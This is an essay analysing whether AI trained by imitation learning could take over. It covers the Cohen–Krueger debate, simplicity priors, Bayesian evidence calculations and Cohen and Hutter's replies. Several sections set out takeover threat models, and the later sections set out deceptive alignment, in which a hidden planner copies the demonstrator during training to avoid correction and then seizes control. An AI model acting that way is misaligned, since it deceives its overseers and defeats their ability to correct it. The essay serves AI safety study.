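# Is an AI that plans like a human, toward roughly human goals, as likely to take over as one that plans better than any human?

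## What is the disagreement about?

Imitation learning builds an AI system by having it copy people. Engineers record what a person did in many situations, then adjust a model (a program with a very large number of tunable values) until it gives high probability to what the person did in each one. Many AI systems are built this way. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also begin by copying people, since they first learn to predict the next word of human-written text.

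Some researchers fear that very capable AI could take over, meaning that an AI system, or a group of them, would gain control over humanity that people could not reverse. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments that an AI that imitates people could cause human extinction, and rejected all six. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate well.

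The people who still worry have two different failures in mind. An AI that copies a person might plan about as well as a person does but toward slightly wrong goals, or it might come to plan far better than any person. In 2019, the AI researchers Michael Cohen and David Krueger disagreed in a few short comments under a forum post about which of these failures was worth worrying about.

Most of what follows uses one example. Suppose a company trains a model on every email, calendar entry and purchase order that an office manager typed over five years, along with what was on her screen at the time. She is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the model copies, and the model is the imitator. When a supplier writes that the chairs will be late, the imitator produces the reply she would probably have written.

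### The exchange of 2019

Krueger had set out his concern earlier that year, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make decisions partly by planning, which means predicting the consequences of actions and comparing them with a goal. The office manager plans when she sees that booking the movers for Friday would conflict with an audit, and books them for Saturday. Krueger reasoned that if engineers train a flexible model, biased toward simple explanations, on enough human decisions, it should learn a good approximation of the process that produced them, including the planning. But the approximation will probably not be exact, so the model might contain a planning process that is "unaligned", meaning that it aims at something other than what people want.

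Such a process would be likely to have instrumental goals, which Krueger saw as the danger. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. The manager may want a larger budget only because it makes nearly everything else in her job easier. Money, power and avoiding shutdown help with a very wide range of aims, so a planner with a mistaken aim could still seek them.

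Krueger did not present this as a proof, and he described himself as quite uncertain how much the whole issue mattered. He allowed that mistakes in imitation might be relatively harmless, and that designers could restrict a model to keep planners out of it. He also noted that people often act on context the model never sees, so the model's solution may look very different from theirs.

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Cohen asked whether AIs that imitate humans could protect the world from more dangerous kinds of AI, for instance by doing the work of a global police force. He suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type in response. A model would be trained to imitate the group's behaviour, frozen once it was accurate enough, and then run. The copies could think much faster than people, and there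 could be very many of them. Cohen thought this seemed "pretty safe" and asked readers for their intuitions.

In the *Just Imitate Humans?* comment thread, Cohen discussed a related post by Krueger. He took Krueger to be worried that an imitator would learn how humans plan before learning what humans want, and would then plan like a human toward some inhuman goal. Cohen did not think this would cause an existential catastrophe. He wrote that human-like planning in the service of very roughly human-like goals did not seem to him "similar at all to take-over-the-world behavior".

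Krueger answered that he agreed, and quoted his own earlier remark about harmless mistakes. But Cohen had described the wrong worry. What Krueger feared was superhuman planning, because he thought it simpler to specify than the human kind. (Cohen replied that the record of human behaviour would rule it out. Krueger called that a very good argument and said he was still deciding how decisive it was.)

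Krueger and Cohen both expected a good imitator to contain a mesa-optimizer, a planner that arises during training without anyone programming it in. Krueger raised this as a warning, but Cohen thought it was the purpose of training an imitator. People are optimizers too, he wrote, only "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" ones, and something would have gone badly wrong if an imitator had not learned to plan in that way. They also agreed that a humanlike planner of this kind with slightly wrong goals would probably not be catastrophic. They disagreed about whether training would produce that planner or a much stronger one.

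Neither man argued at length for their shared view of the weaker planner, though, and Krueger originally wrote only that mistakes "may" be harmless. Others in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread disputed the view. One objection was that a safe imitator would have to model human values accurately, which is demanding. Cohen answered that complete apathy to human life would be a very extreme error in a model of a human, and that small or moderate errors did not look world-ending to him. Another objection was that people themselves are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so a faithful copy would not be either. A commenter also asked whether imitated managers might develop ambitions to take over the world and reshape it to their own ideals. The same commenter asked whether billions of imitators with inhuman values would be a potential catastrophe if they could collectively take over, even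 if each one was ordinary.

Cohen's replies to these points were reasonable but relied mostly on intuition. He and Krueger both started by assuming that human-like planning is safe, and nobody in the thread established that it is.

### Better plans, faster thought, more copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three forms of superhuman intelligence, and the differences matter a good deal for an AI that imitates humans. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

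For the office manager, speed would mean an imitator that answers her morning's correspondence in two seconds, with the same replies she would have sent by noon. The collective form would be ten thousand copies of the imitator, each running one office about as well as she runs hers. Quality would mean an AI that could plan leases, deliveries and staffing in a way no manager would have found, however long she worked at it.

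Krueger used "superhuman planning" to mean finding better plans than the best people could find from the same information. Running faster or in more copies does not count. Cohen had listed those two advantages for his imitators, and he was happy for them to think faster than people and outnumber them. Whether that is as harmless as it seemed to him is a separate question from whether any one imitator plans better than the person it imitates.

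The boundary between planning like a human and planning better than any human is a little blurred in practice. A manager plans better with a month to think than with an hour, so an AI that imitates her but thinks faster will look cleverer than she is to anyone who sees only the deadline and the result. A sensible test is whether she, or the best manager alive, could have found the plan given enough time. If so, the AI was faster than a human but did not plan beyond human ability.

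People plan only a short way ahead, rely on rules of thumb and stop when a plan is good enough. A manager who needs a printer by Thursday phones three suppliers and picks the cheapest one that can deliver. She does not phone a fourth or consider buying one of the suppliers. Cohen and Hutter describe human reasoning from ends to means as a bit lazy and of pretty high quality, and contrast it with optimal reasoning, which would use every resource physically within reach. They think several arguments for the danger of imitators shift, unnoticed, from the human kind to the optimal kind. That complaint is fair, but their contrast omits planners that are far better than any person, and could be dangerous for that reason, while still well short of optimal.

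### Planning and goals are separate questions

An AI's planning ability does not determine its goals. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists the two separately among the conditions for an AI to seek takeover rationally. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out, and its behaviour must come from that process. It must also have goals of a suitable kind. Its incentives and constraints must together make takeover worth seeking. Most of the exchange between Cohen and Krueger concerned planning and goals, which can combine in four ways.

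In the table, "roughly human goals" are goals that resemble those of ordinary people but contain errors of content, weight or scope. "Alien goals" are goals that no ordinary person has.

| | Roughly human goals | Alien goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like planning** | The imitator cares somewhat too much about its standing with the director. It hides a late delivery, blames the courier and drops the matter once the complaints stop. | The imitator cares only about how many calendar slots are full. It books pointless meetings until somebody checks the calendar and switches it off. |
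| **Superhuman planning** | The imitator wants the office to run without interruption, and wants it too much. It finds a sequence of contracts, loans and favours after which no director, creditor or government is able to interrupt it. | The imitator cares only about full calendar slots. It behaves as a model employee for years, because it has worked out that this is the surest route to controlling every calendar there is. |

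Cohen's comment covers two different cases in this table. He first described an imitator that plans like a human toward "some inhuman goal", which is the upper right case. He then defended the safety of human-like planning for "very roughly human-like goals", which is the upper left. Krueger agreed with him without separating the two. The upper left is easier to defend because the world is already full of people with slightly faulty values and ordinary planning ability. The upper right has no such precedent, and it would be safe only if the planning were too weak to do much damage or someone noticed in time.

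Krueger's fear covers the whole lower row, and he did not say how wrong the goals would have to be. The lower left cell is hard to judge because human history gives little guidance about it, as a reader of Cohen and Hutter argued on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader wrote that no one has ever controlled humanity because no one has ever been able to, so we can't infer how many people would decline if they could. Someone else replied that wealth and power bring diminishing returns, and that very few people would want to control humanity. The first reader said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, supposing they could get it and spend it freely. That is a guess, and nobody in the discussion had data. But his objection weakens any argument that people would not want to take over because they never have. He agreed that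 imitation learning is probably safe, but only because he doubted it would give an AI the ability to take over.

Krueger's example of an error in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* does not fit neatly into the table. A person might plan over a limited time, or toward a goal whose value has a ceiling, and the imitator might infer a version of the process without the limit. A missing ceiling is clearly an error in the goal, because the manager wants enough paper in the cupboard and the imitator's goal is always to have more. A missing time limit could be an error in either the goal or the planning. If the manager looks only one quarter ahead because she cannot foresee anything beyond it, an imitator that can predict ten years ahead is a better planner. If she looks one quarter ahead because she is leaving in the spring and does not care what happens afterwards, an imitator whose goal covers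 the next ten years does not share her goal. Her emails might well look the same in both cases.

### From copying to scoring

Cohen described an idealised imitator and assumed unlimited computation for fitting it to its data. The closest existing system is the base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model learns from millions of demonstrators instead of one household or one manager, and it can continue a legal brief or a teenager's diary as readily as an email about chairs. The old argument applies fairly directly to base models.

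Most people who use AI, however, are not using a base model. Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a higher score. Suppose the company now scores its imitator each month on money saved, so that resembling the manager is no longer the goal of training, or at least not the only goal. If the imitator happens to find a trick with supplier contracts that the real manager would never have tried, and it saves money, training makes the imitator more likely to use it again.

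Cohen himself thinks this difference is very important. He and Hutter conclude that the risk from imitators is small. They see a much larger risk in reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, because developers train those to be competent, not to resemble people. They want regulators to treat the two differently. So one can accept everything Cohen says about pure imitators and still worry about a system that began as one.

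### What "comparable risk" could mean

Asking whether human-like planning with faulty goals is as dangerous as superhuman planning means comparing at least three quantities. They fit together in a simple way:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × harm, given success

Comparable risk could mean that both kinds of system are equally likely to attempt a takeover. Whether they are depends mainly on their motives and opportunities, but also on how well they plan. A poor planner might never think of taking over, or might try it foolishly, while a very good one would have reason to wait until it expected to win.

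The two kinds of system could also be comparable in their chance of success once an attempt is under way, which depends directly on the quality of planning. As an invented example, suppose each kind attempts a takeover with probability one in a thousand, but the human-like planner's attempts succeed one time in a million and the superhuman planner's one time in two. Both are equally likely to make an attempt, but the superhuman planner's attempt is 500,000 times as likely to succeed, and a takeover by it is therefore 500,000 times as likely. The real values are unknown, and they would shift if a single attempt involved a million fast copies acting together.

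Finally, the two AIs might or might not do equal harm after taking over, and that depends much more on their goals than on how well they plan. Cohen and Hutter observe that very few humans would accept human extinction even if they had total control. An imitator that somehow took over the world with a slightly distorted version of the office manager's values might therefore keep everyone alive, but under an arrangement they could never undo. The AI that wants full calendar slots has no particular reason to keep people alive once it can fill in the calendars itself.

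## Would copying people teach a machine superhuman planning because it is simpler?

A perfect planner can be described briefly. It lists the available actions, predicts all the consequences of each, scores the results against its goal, and takes the action with the highest score. Describing how the office manager plans takes much longer, because it means specifying how far ahead she looks, which options occur to her, when she stops searching, and what she does when she is tired. Krueger worried that this difference in length could lead an imitator to learn something close to the perfect planner, even though an imperfect one had produced every example in its training data.

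### Why the shorter description might win

Krueger thought planning without limits was presumably simpler "according to most reasonable priors". A prior is the weight a learner gives each possible explanation before it sees any data. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in an explanation's description halves its weight, so an explanation ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

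In Krueger's example from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the imitator fails to learn a limit on how far ahead the person plans or on how much of something they count. If the office manager's planning were a computer program, one line might stop the predictions at the end of the quarter, and another might stop the count of boxes of paper at twenty. Deleting both lines would leave a shorter program that still plans.

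Krueger also assumed that a flexible model favours simple explanations. In the comments under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, he said the core of his argument was an intuition that simplicity priors would favour something like a planning process over something like a lookup table, which stores a response for each situation.

That intuition seems right, but it supports less than Krueger needs. Suppose the company recorded 100 of the manager's actions on each of 250 working days a year. Over five years that makes 125,000 actions, and a table that used 20 bits for each would take up 2.5 million bits. A planner, together with the relevant facts about the office, might need a tenth of that, so simplicity very strongly favours planning over memorising. Removing the human limits from the planner saves perhaps another thousand bits, so simplicity favours that change far less, and much less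 data can outweigh it.

Unlimited planning may also not be simpler for a neural network. A short program can take a very long time to run, and a network has a limited number of layers. In the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread, Cohen pointed out that planning against opponents is, in general, extremely hard to compute. He expected a learner to arrive at models of the common human biases fairly naturally, because they are the obvious shortcuts for saving time and memory. If he is right, a network might need far fewer extra bits to represent the limits on human planning than a comparison of program lengths suggests. But a network may not take the same shortcuts as the manager. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters while saving time in ways that no grandmaster does.

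Cohen also argued in the thread that an imitator has to predict what people do only in the situations they are actually in, while a planner also has to predict what would follow from actions nobody took. To predict the manager's next email, an imitator does not need information about what would happen if she bought one of her suppliers, but an unlimited planner does, and that information makes its description longer. This supports Cohen's case more for a model trained on one office than for a large language model, whose training data already includes a great deal about corporate acquisitions for other reasons.

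### What the record of behaviour rules out

Cohen answered Krueger by imagining a Bayesian predictor, an ideal learner that considers every possible explanation of its data and adjusts how much weight it gives each one as evidence comes in. For each goal a person might have, one explanation is that the person is a superhuman planner pursuing that goal. Cohen argued that for most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly elaborate, which the people in the data don't do. He expected these explanations to be "immediately eliminated". An explanation that combined human-like planning with a slightly wrong goal might keep some weight for longer, since it predicts nearly the right behaviour.

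Some invented numbers show how this could go. Suppose the limits on human planning take 1,000 extra bits to describe, so that the unbounded planner starts with 2^1000 times the weight of the human-like one. Suppose also that each observed action favours the human-like explanation by 0.5 bits on average. That is a modest amount. It means that the human-like explanation typically gives the manager's actual behaviour about 1.4 times the probability that its rival does. After n actions, the odds in favour of the unbounded planner are:

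odds = 2^(1000 − 0.5n)

| Actions observed | Odds for the unbounded planner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2^1000 |
| 1,900 | 2^50 |
| 2,000 | even |
| 2,100 | 2^−50 |
| 4,000 | 2^−1000 |
| 125,000 (the full record) | 2^−61,500 |

At 100 actions a day, the unbounded planner loses its lead after 20 working days. The odds change abruptly, from about a million billion to one in its favour at 1,900 actions to about a million billion to one against it two days later. Real evidence arrives unevenly, so the turning point would not be so exact, but evidence that keeps accumulating at a steady average rate will eventually outweigh a fixed head start.

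Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, developed the same trade-off into a theory of what neural networks learn. They treat learning as compression. An explanation p costs the bits needed to describe it, plus some wasted bits for each example that it predicts less well than the truth would:

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the length of the explanation, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits wasted on each example. A learner that minimises the total will switch to a longer explanation once N exceeds the extra length divided by the bits it saves per example. With the numbers above, the threshold is 1,000 divided by 0.5, or 2,000 actions.

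Marty and colleagues tested their theory on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's shape was the real basis for the answer. Its colour was an easier but unreliable clue, because the link between colour and answer could change between training and testing. A small pattern at the edge of each image also helped, but only if the network had memorised a whole bank of such patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched from one kind of clue to another in the same order as an ideal compressor would. This is decent support for the general form of Cohen's reply, but sorting digits is very different from imitating a planner, and nobody has measured L or D for human planning.

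Half a bit per action may be far too low for the planners Cohen had in mind. A planner that would already have taken over the world is a poor explanation of a manager who is still ordering chairs. If an explanation gives a probability of one in a million to something the manager did, and the human-like explanation gives it a probability close to one, that action favors the human-like explanation by about 20 bits. Fifty such actions would offset the 1,000 bits needed to describe human limits.

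A less extreme planner would be harder to rule out, but simplicity also favours it less. Suppose the imitator considers whether the manager looks twelve quarters ahead instead of one. Writing "twelve" in the program takes about as many bits as writing "one". Shortening the program requires deleting the limit altogether. So the simplicity prior most favours the planners whose behaviour differs most from hers, at least where the limit affects what she does on an ordinary day.

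### When both explanations fit the record

Cohen's reply fails if the two explanations predict the same observed actions. Each action then provides zero bits of evidence, so the odds stay at 2^1000 to 1 in favour of the unbounded planner, whether 4,000 actions are observed or 4 million. Much of an office manager's work is like this. For example, when a courier proposes Tuesday and Tuesday is free, a person who plans only a short way ahead may type "Tuesday is fine", and so may a planner with an endless horizon.

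The problem would be total only if the explanations agreed about everything on record, which is unlikely over five years. But human planning has many limits, and an imitator could learn most of them while missing a few. Suppose the manager has access to the company's reserve fund and leaves it alone, even when a clever use of it would serve her goals. Suppose also that this restraint takes 100 bits to describe, affects one action in 10,000, and improves the prediction of each such action by 5 bits when a model includes it. Her record of 125,000 actions contains about a dozen of these occasions, so including the restraint would improve predictions by about 62 bits in total, which is less than the 100 bits needed to describe it. An ideal learner with a simplicity prior would therefore finish its training without a model of why she leaves the fund alone, even though it could accurately model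 how she orders chairs.

A commenter in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread described a similar gap in goals. The people who supply the training data might value real experiences over fake ones but never be in a situation that shows it. An imitator could then fill the universe with people who live in virtual reality without knowing it, and nothing in its training would have counted against the plan. The commenter claimed more generally that it takes little data to locate the idea of an optimizer but a lot to pin down human values. It seems to take a lot of data to pin down the rarer human limits, too.

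More varied demonstrators would help. A base model's training data describes treasurers, ministers and heirs as well as office managers, so situations that arise a dozen times in one career appear in it very often. Some of those people used their power badly, and the model learns from them too.

Cohen mentioned a formal result in the thread about a predictor that always uses the explanation with the highest weight. If the true explanation has some weight at the start, then with enough data the predictor's predictions, even about the distant future, will get as close to the truth as anyone likes. This doesn't settle the question, because the result doesn't specify how much data is enough and covers only more data from the same source. An office manager who suddenly controls a national budget is a different source. Cohen also acknowledged that a real system, unlike the ideal predictor, would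 not compare all possible models.

One version of his proposal partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar situations. In it, the imitator hands control back to real people whenever it expects to learn enough by watching them. For example, if it gives similar weight to two explanations that disagree about what the manager would do with a national budget, it asks her, and her answer counts as evidence against one of them.

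However, the imitator uses its current beliefs to estimate how much it would learn by asking. If those beliefs favor the unbounded planner by 2^1000 to one, it expects to learn almost nothing and does not ask. Cohen's guarantee for this design has the same weakness. It bounds the imitator's error by the threshold for asking divided by the weight on the true explanation. When that weight is close to 2^−1000, the bound is too large to be useful unless the threshold is so tiny that the imitator asks about nearly everything. The remedy works well when the evidence has already made the two explanations close in probability, but it does little when the data contain hardly any evidence of the limit on human planning.

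### Could an imitator plan perfectly in only a few contexts?

Cohen and Hutter returned to Krueger's argument in 2025 and named it the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. In their version, an imitator finds that the simplest description of some human actions is "accomplish X (optimally)". In a similar context later, it pursues X optimally instead of as a human would, and pursuing X optimally typically involves gaining control over humanity. They accept that optimal planning is often a simpler concept than human planning, but they deny that the rest of the argument follows.

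Cohen and Hutter consider the case in which every recorded action in some context happens to be optimal. For example, the manager might always choose between the same three couriers and always pick the best one. Those choices couldn't distinguish her planning from perfect planning, and Occam's razor might seem to favour perfect planning. They reply that a predictor has to model the whole dataset. A model on which people plan like people in most contexts, but plan perfectly for goals X, Y and Z in special contexts A, B and C, would be "curiously cumbersome".

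A machine that copies the manager already needs a description of her limits to predict her other actions, and that description also predicts her choice of courier. A special rule for couriers would make the machine's model of her longer without improving its predictions.

If every action in the dataset were optimal, there would be no human-like contexts to justify the added complexity of modelling human limits. Cohen and Hutter doubt that anybody could build such a dataset, because people cannot generally recognise which actions are optimal. They add that even very thorough human work, like agonising for hours over the wording of a paper or manufacturing ever smaller chips, is easy to tell apart from taking over the world to be sure of succeeding.

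Cohen and Hutter also discuss an argument, which they do not attribute to Krueger, that real learning systems are messy and so might settle on a wrong explanation very similar to the right one. They answer that training selects an explanation by how well it explains the data, not by how well similar explanations do. If a small change would improve the explanation, they expect an advanced learner to make it.

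The point about the whole dataset is convincing against an imitator that switches to perfect planning in a few places, but it doesn't cover one that has dropped a single limit everywhere, like the time horizon in Krueger's example. That model is shorter than the accurate one, so only the data can rule it out, and as the reserve fund shows, the data may contain little evidence against it. Restoring the missing limit might take only a small edit, but training may not make that edit if it barely improves the model's predictions.

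In 2019, a commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raised a related defence, which was to train a second model, a discriminator, to tell the imitator's actions from the person's. If the imitator learned the wrong model of how the person makes decisions and tried to seize the AI lab by force, even a simple discriminator could detect that the person would not do that. The commenter allowed that subtler plans might get past the discriminator unless it could also inspect the imitator's internal workings. Krueger replied that he did not think it realistic to assume such an ideal discriminator. He wanted to know what might go wrong when people tried to build imitators in the coming decades.

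### A dangerous period during training

Krueger also had practical systems in mind when he responded to Cohen's elimination argument, and was imagining a learner closer to a deep neural network than to a Bayesian predictor. One view, he wrote, is that such networks learn through a series of "aha" moments, in which they find or revise a very general explanation of the data. Between those moments, they do something more like memorising the cases that don't fit.

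Many children learning English do something similar. They discover that adding "-ed" puts a verb in the past, and for a while they say "goed" and "eated" because they haven't yet learned the exceptions. Krueger thought a network might likewise learn planning first and its heuristics and restrictions later. That would leave a dangerous window between when the network starts planning and when it is planning "like a human, warts and all".

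Even the ideal learner can pass through such a window. In the worked example, the unbounded planner leads the human-like one for the first 2,000 actions. But a cruder explanation may beat both early in training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the learner has three explanations to choose from.

| Explanation of the manager's actions | Length in bits | Bits wasted per action |
|---|---|---|
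| Surface habits, such as repeating the date in a reply | 200 | 3 |
| Planning without limits | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Planning with human limits | 6,000 | 0 |

Surface habits have the lowest total for the first 1,920 actions, planning without limits has the lowest from there to 2,000, and planning with human limits has the lowest after that. The dangerous period therefore lasts for 80 actions, which is less than one day of the manager's work.

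The length of the window depends on how badly the unlimited planner predicts her. If it wastes 0.6 bits per action instead of 0.5, there is no window, because the learner goes straight from surface habits to human-like planning at about 1,930 actions. If it wastes only 0.05 bits, the window runs from about 1,630 actions to 20,000. A long window therefore requires an unlimited planner that usually acts much as she would. That is somewhat reassuring about its behaviour in the office, but not with the reserve fund. A real network might take longer than an ideal learner to find the better explanation, which would lengthen the window.

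Cohen was fairly optimistic that strong training, combined with penalties for using too much computation, would eliminate unwanted planners by the end of training. On that view, a planner that exists only partway through training does no harm as long as people use only the final model. It could be dangerous if developers use an unfinished model, or if the planner survives the rest of training, perhaps by imitating the manager on purpose.

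One commenter in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread expected the planner to survive and improve. The commenter thought an imitator would start as a jumble of heuristics that did decently well, and would eventually have to become something like an agent to copy people any better. The first agent to form would not be a perfectly accurate copy. Further training could then make its values and heuristics more human, or it could make the agent "more rational and smart" and so better at predicting and mimicking people. The commenter thought the second was more likely, and that the result would resemble a human with more random and alien values and perhaps greater intelligence.

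This depends on how the imitator uses the planner. If the imitator simply carries out the planner's plans, greater intelligence makes the imitation worse. An agent that finds a better supplier than the manager did has given the wrong answer, and training will push it back toward her choice. Greater intelligence helps only if the agent uses it to work out what she would do. The commenter seems to have had that kind of agent in mind, but did not explain why training would produce it instead of a plain model of the manager. Cohen replied, also from intuition, that he felt fairly comfortable about weeding out such agents by favouring models that are fast or use little memory.

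### What networks learn first

Studies of real networks give some support to Krueger's general point that networks learn simple things first. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop during training, reviews much of this work. Networks that sort items into classes first learn the differences between class averages, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later patterns among three or more features. Language models show a similar progression. Very early in training, their predictions follow how common each word is. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that a small part of the network soon learns to predict the next word from the current word alone.

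*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, likewise reports that language models first learn how often short sequences of words occur and fit more complex structure later. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same pattern in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. It also notes that in ordinary supervised learning, networks learn simpler features first, both as training goes on and as the training set grows. This makes it more reasonable to read a calculation about amounts of data, like the one for the manager, as a rough timeline of training.

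But these studies count a pattern as simple if it involves few features at a time, while Krueger calls a process simple if it has a short description. Unlimited planning has a short description, but it is very complicated by the studies' measure because the right action can depend on a long chain of consequences and on many facts at once. The studies suggest that an imitator will learn the manager's stock phrases well before it learns any kind of planning, which fits the commenter's jumble of heuristics. They don't show whether it would learn unlimited planning before the limited kind.

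*Position* raises a possibility that would weaken Krueger's argument. Networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in their data, and favour simple patterns only because those happen to be common. If so, the imitator should learn human limits early. Every week the manager phones three suppliers and picks the cheapest, while nobody in the record ever plans without limits, so the imitator would learn her rules of thumb first and build its planning around them. It would still be late to learn the limits that show up once a year, if it learned them at all.

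Better evidence for Krueger's sudden insights comes from grokking, which researchers have seen in small networks trained on arithmetic. The network memorises the answers in its training set, remains unable to solve new problems for a long time, and then rather suddenly becomes able to solve them. So a network can learn a general rule suddenly, but in these experiments it learns the rule that produced the training data. That would correspond to a planner with its human limits already in place, not to a broader planner that acquires its limits later. Arithmetic tables also lack the many irregularities of human behaviour, so they're a poor place to look for a stage like the one in which children say "goed".

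Nobody seems to have tested for the dangerous period directly, by training an imitator on a planner with known limits and checking whether it goes through a stage of planning without them. The experiment looks feasible, since researchers have already found networks that look several moves ahead in board games. They could write a program that plays a game by looking exactly two moves ahead, train a network to copy it, and save the network at many points during training. They would then test each saved copy on positions where looking six moves ahead leads to a different choice than looking two ahead. If some copies chose like a six-move player before the network learned to choose like the two-move program, that would be a small instance of what Krueger feared. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a program with a single, simple limit is much easier to copy than a person.

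## Could a superhuman planner hide behind good imitation during training?

Cohen replied to Krueger that the record of human behaviour would rule out a superhuman planner. That argument fails if the planner accurately predicts what the office manager would type and types it for as long as training lasts. Suppose the imitator contains a planner whose only goal is to fill calendar slots. It has worked out that training will alter any model that answers unlike the manager, so it answers as she would. Later, when it runs the company's bookings and is no longer being trained, it starts filling calendars.

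This hidden planner predicts the manager's 125,000 recorded actions as well as an honest imitator does, so they provide no evidence against it. An honest imitator would eventually have learned from a longer record that she leaves the reserve fund alone, but a longer record would not expose a hidden planner, which copies whatever actions the engineers add. Any case against it has to rest either on reasons why training would not produce such a planner or on a way of running the imitator that limits what the planner can do.

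### Does imitating a planner put a planner inside the machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, put one reason for worry into a single sentence in January 2023. If a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning, he wrote, then "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Means-end reasoning is another name for planning. Cohen and Hutter call this the Rational Subroutine Argument, a subroutine being a part of a program that does one job when the rest of the program calls on it. They set it out in two premises:

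1. If an imitator can simulate people planning, the ability to plan exists somewhere within it.
2. The planning subroutine will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, so it will do that.

Yudkowsky's sentence states only the first premise, which is hard to deny. An imitator that correctly predicts that the manager will reschedule the movers for Saturday must somehow represent the clash with Friday's audit. But this shows only that the imitator can plan about as well as she can.

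Cohen and Hutter object to the second premise, arguing that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, the available actions and the effects of those actions, and returns a list of actions. They imagine one that plans how to manufacture computers using keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. Its output is a list of keystrokes in a computer's memory, and no computers are made until something executes them.

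They allow an exception when the available actions are to write values into those same memory locations, because finishing the plan would then also carry it out. But an imitator has no reason to give its subroutine that problem, because the manager it imitates does not plan by writing values into the imitator's memory.

This is a good reply to the argument as stated, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because the company connects the imitator's output to a real mail account. When the imitator predicts that the manager would email the movers, the email goes out. The only reason a superhuman plan stays in memory is that outputting it would mispredict what she would do. So the reply holds only if the imitator keeps predicting her accurately, and a hidden planner would stop doing that once training ended.

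### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described how such a planner might arise, and called the result deceptive alignment. They argued only that it might happen, and their examples came from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter report that Hubinger thinks the reasoning applies to every way of training a model, so they tested it by rewriting it for imitators.

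After each example, training slightly shifts the network's parameters (its tunable values) in whatever direction would have given the manager's actual action a higher probability. This small shift is a gradient update. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training produces a network in which a planner with a goal of its own controls the output.
2. The planner believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
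3. It expects to achieve more of its goal if its parameters stay as they are, so during training it outputs what the manager would have done.
4. After training, it acts on its goal, and takes control if it can.

The planner must also have a goal that extends beyond the current training update. A planner whose only goal was to predict the current email would have no reason to wait for a later opportunity.

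### What could the planner know about its own position?

Cohen and Hutter deny that the beliefs in step 2 would arise naturally. A planner inside the network receives an input and influences a calculation, which then ends. Training keeps the planner only if it improves the prediction, regardless of what happens afterwards. The planner could therefore treat its world as ending with the calculation. It might know a great deal about offices and suppliers, which it needs to predict the manager, without modelling its own choices as affecting them.

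Cohen and Hutter develop this point most fully against an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008. A good predictor has to choose what to think about next, and Yudkowsky suggested that whatever makes those choices might seize control of the world to get more resources for predicting. Cohen and Hutter compare two models such a planner could have of its own actions. In the smaller model, its choices affect only a single calculation. In the larger one, they also change the state of a computer on Earth, and so affect the Earth. Both models fit everything the planner has observed, but the larger one needs extra rules for how each possible choice would alter the computer, including choices the planner never makes. Those rules don't follow from knowledge of how the Earth works, so Occam's razor favours the smaller model.

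A calculation could in principle affect the outside world by disturbing the hardware it runs on. But engineers build computers to prevent this, so it is very unlikely to happen by accident, and a planner that doesn't know it can affect the world has no reason to try.

This reply is strong for the office imitator during training, because the manager finished her record before training began. The next email in the record is the same whatever the planner outputs, so the planner never sees any effect of its choices on the company.

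The argument that a planner would have no reason to hide is weaker once the imitator is deployed, because it can then see evidence that its outputs affect the world. For example, it might write to a supplier and find the supplier's answer in its input the next day. A planner that first learned this from the answer could not have been hiding for that reason during training, but it might change its behaviour afterwards if its goal concerned the world at all.

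The training data of large language models also includes descriptions of how companies train and sell such models, so the facts in step 2 are available to them. Cohen and Hutter could answer that a model can contain the information that such systems exist without connecting its own choices to one of them, and that the connection takes extra bits without improving any prediction. That seems right, but nobody has measured how many. A model already good at working out who wrote a text, and in what circumstances, might need very few.

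### Would training wear the planner away?

Even a planner with all the right beliefs might not survive training. If the network imitates well, some part of it must work out what the manager would do, so the planner's only job during training is to approve that part's answer. Cohen and Hutter compare this to the job of a queen who must never make a decision, and say "a rock could do it just as well". A fixed instruction to approve every answer could replace a planner that does so 125,000 times.

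If the planner and its goal take 5,000 bits to describe and the fixed instruction takes one bit, a simplicity prior favours the honest network by 4,999 bits, and the record never reduces that advantage. Cohen and Hutter add that even without a preference for simplicity, the network would predict better if training reused the planner's parameters for something helpful, such as recognising exceptions to the manager's habits.

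They also don't think the planner could protect itself by imitating well. The manager is not perfectly predictable, so training keeps adjusting parameters even when the network does about as well as it can. The planner can only approve the imitation or refuse to, and it has to approve to stay hidden. That leaves it no way to steer updates to a very large number of parameters.

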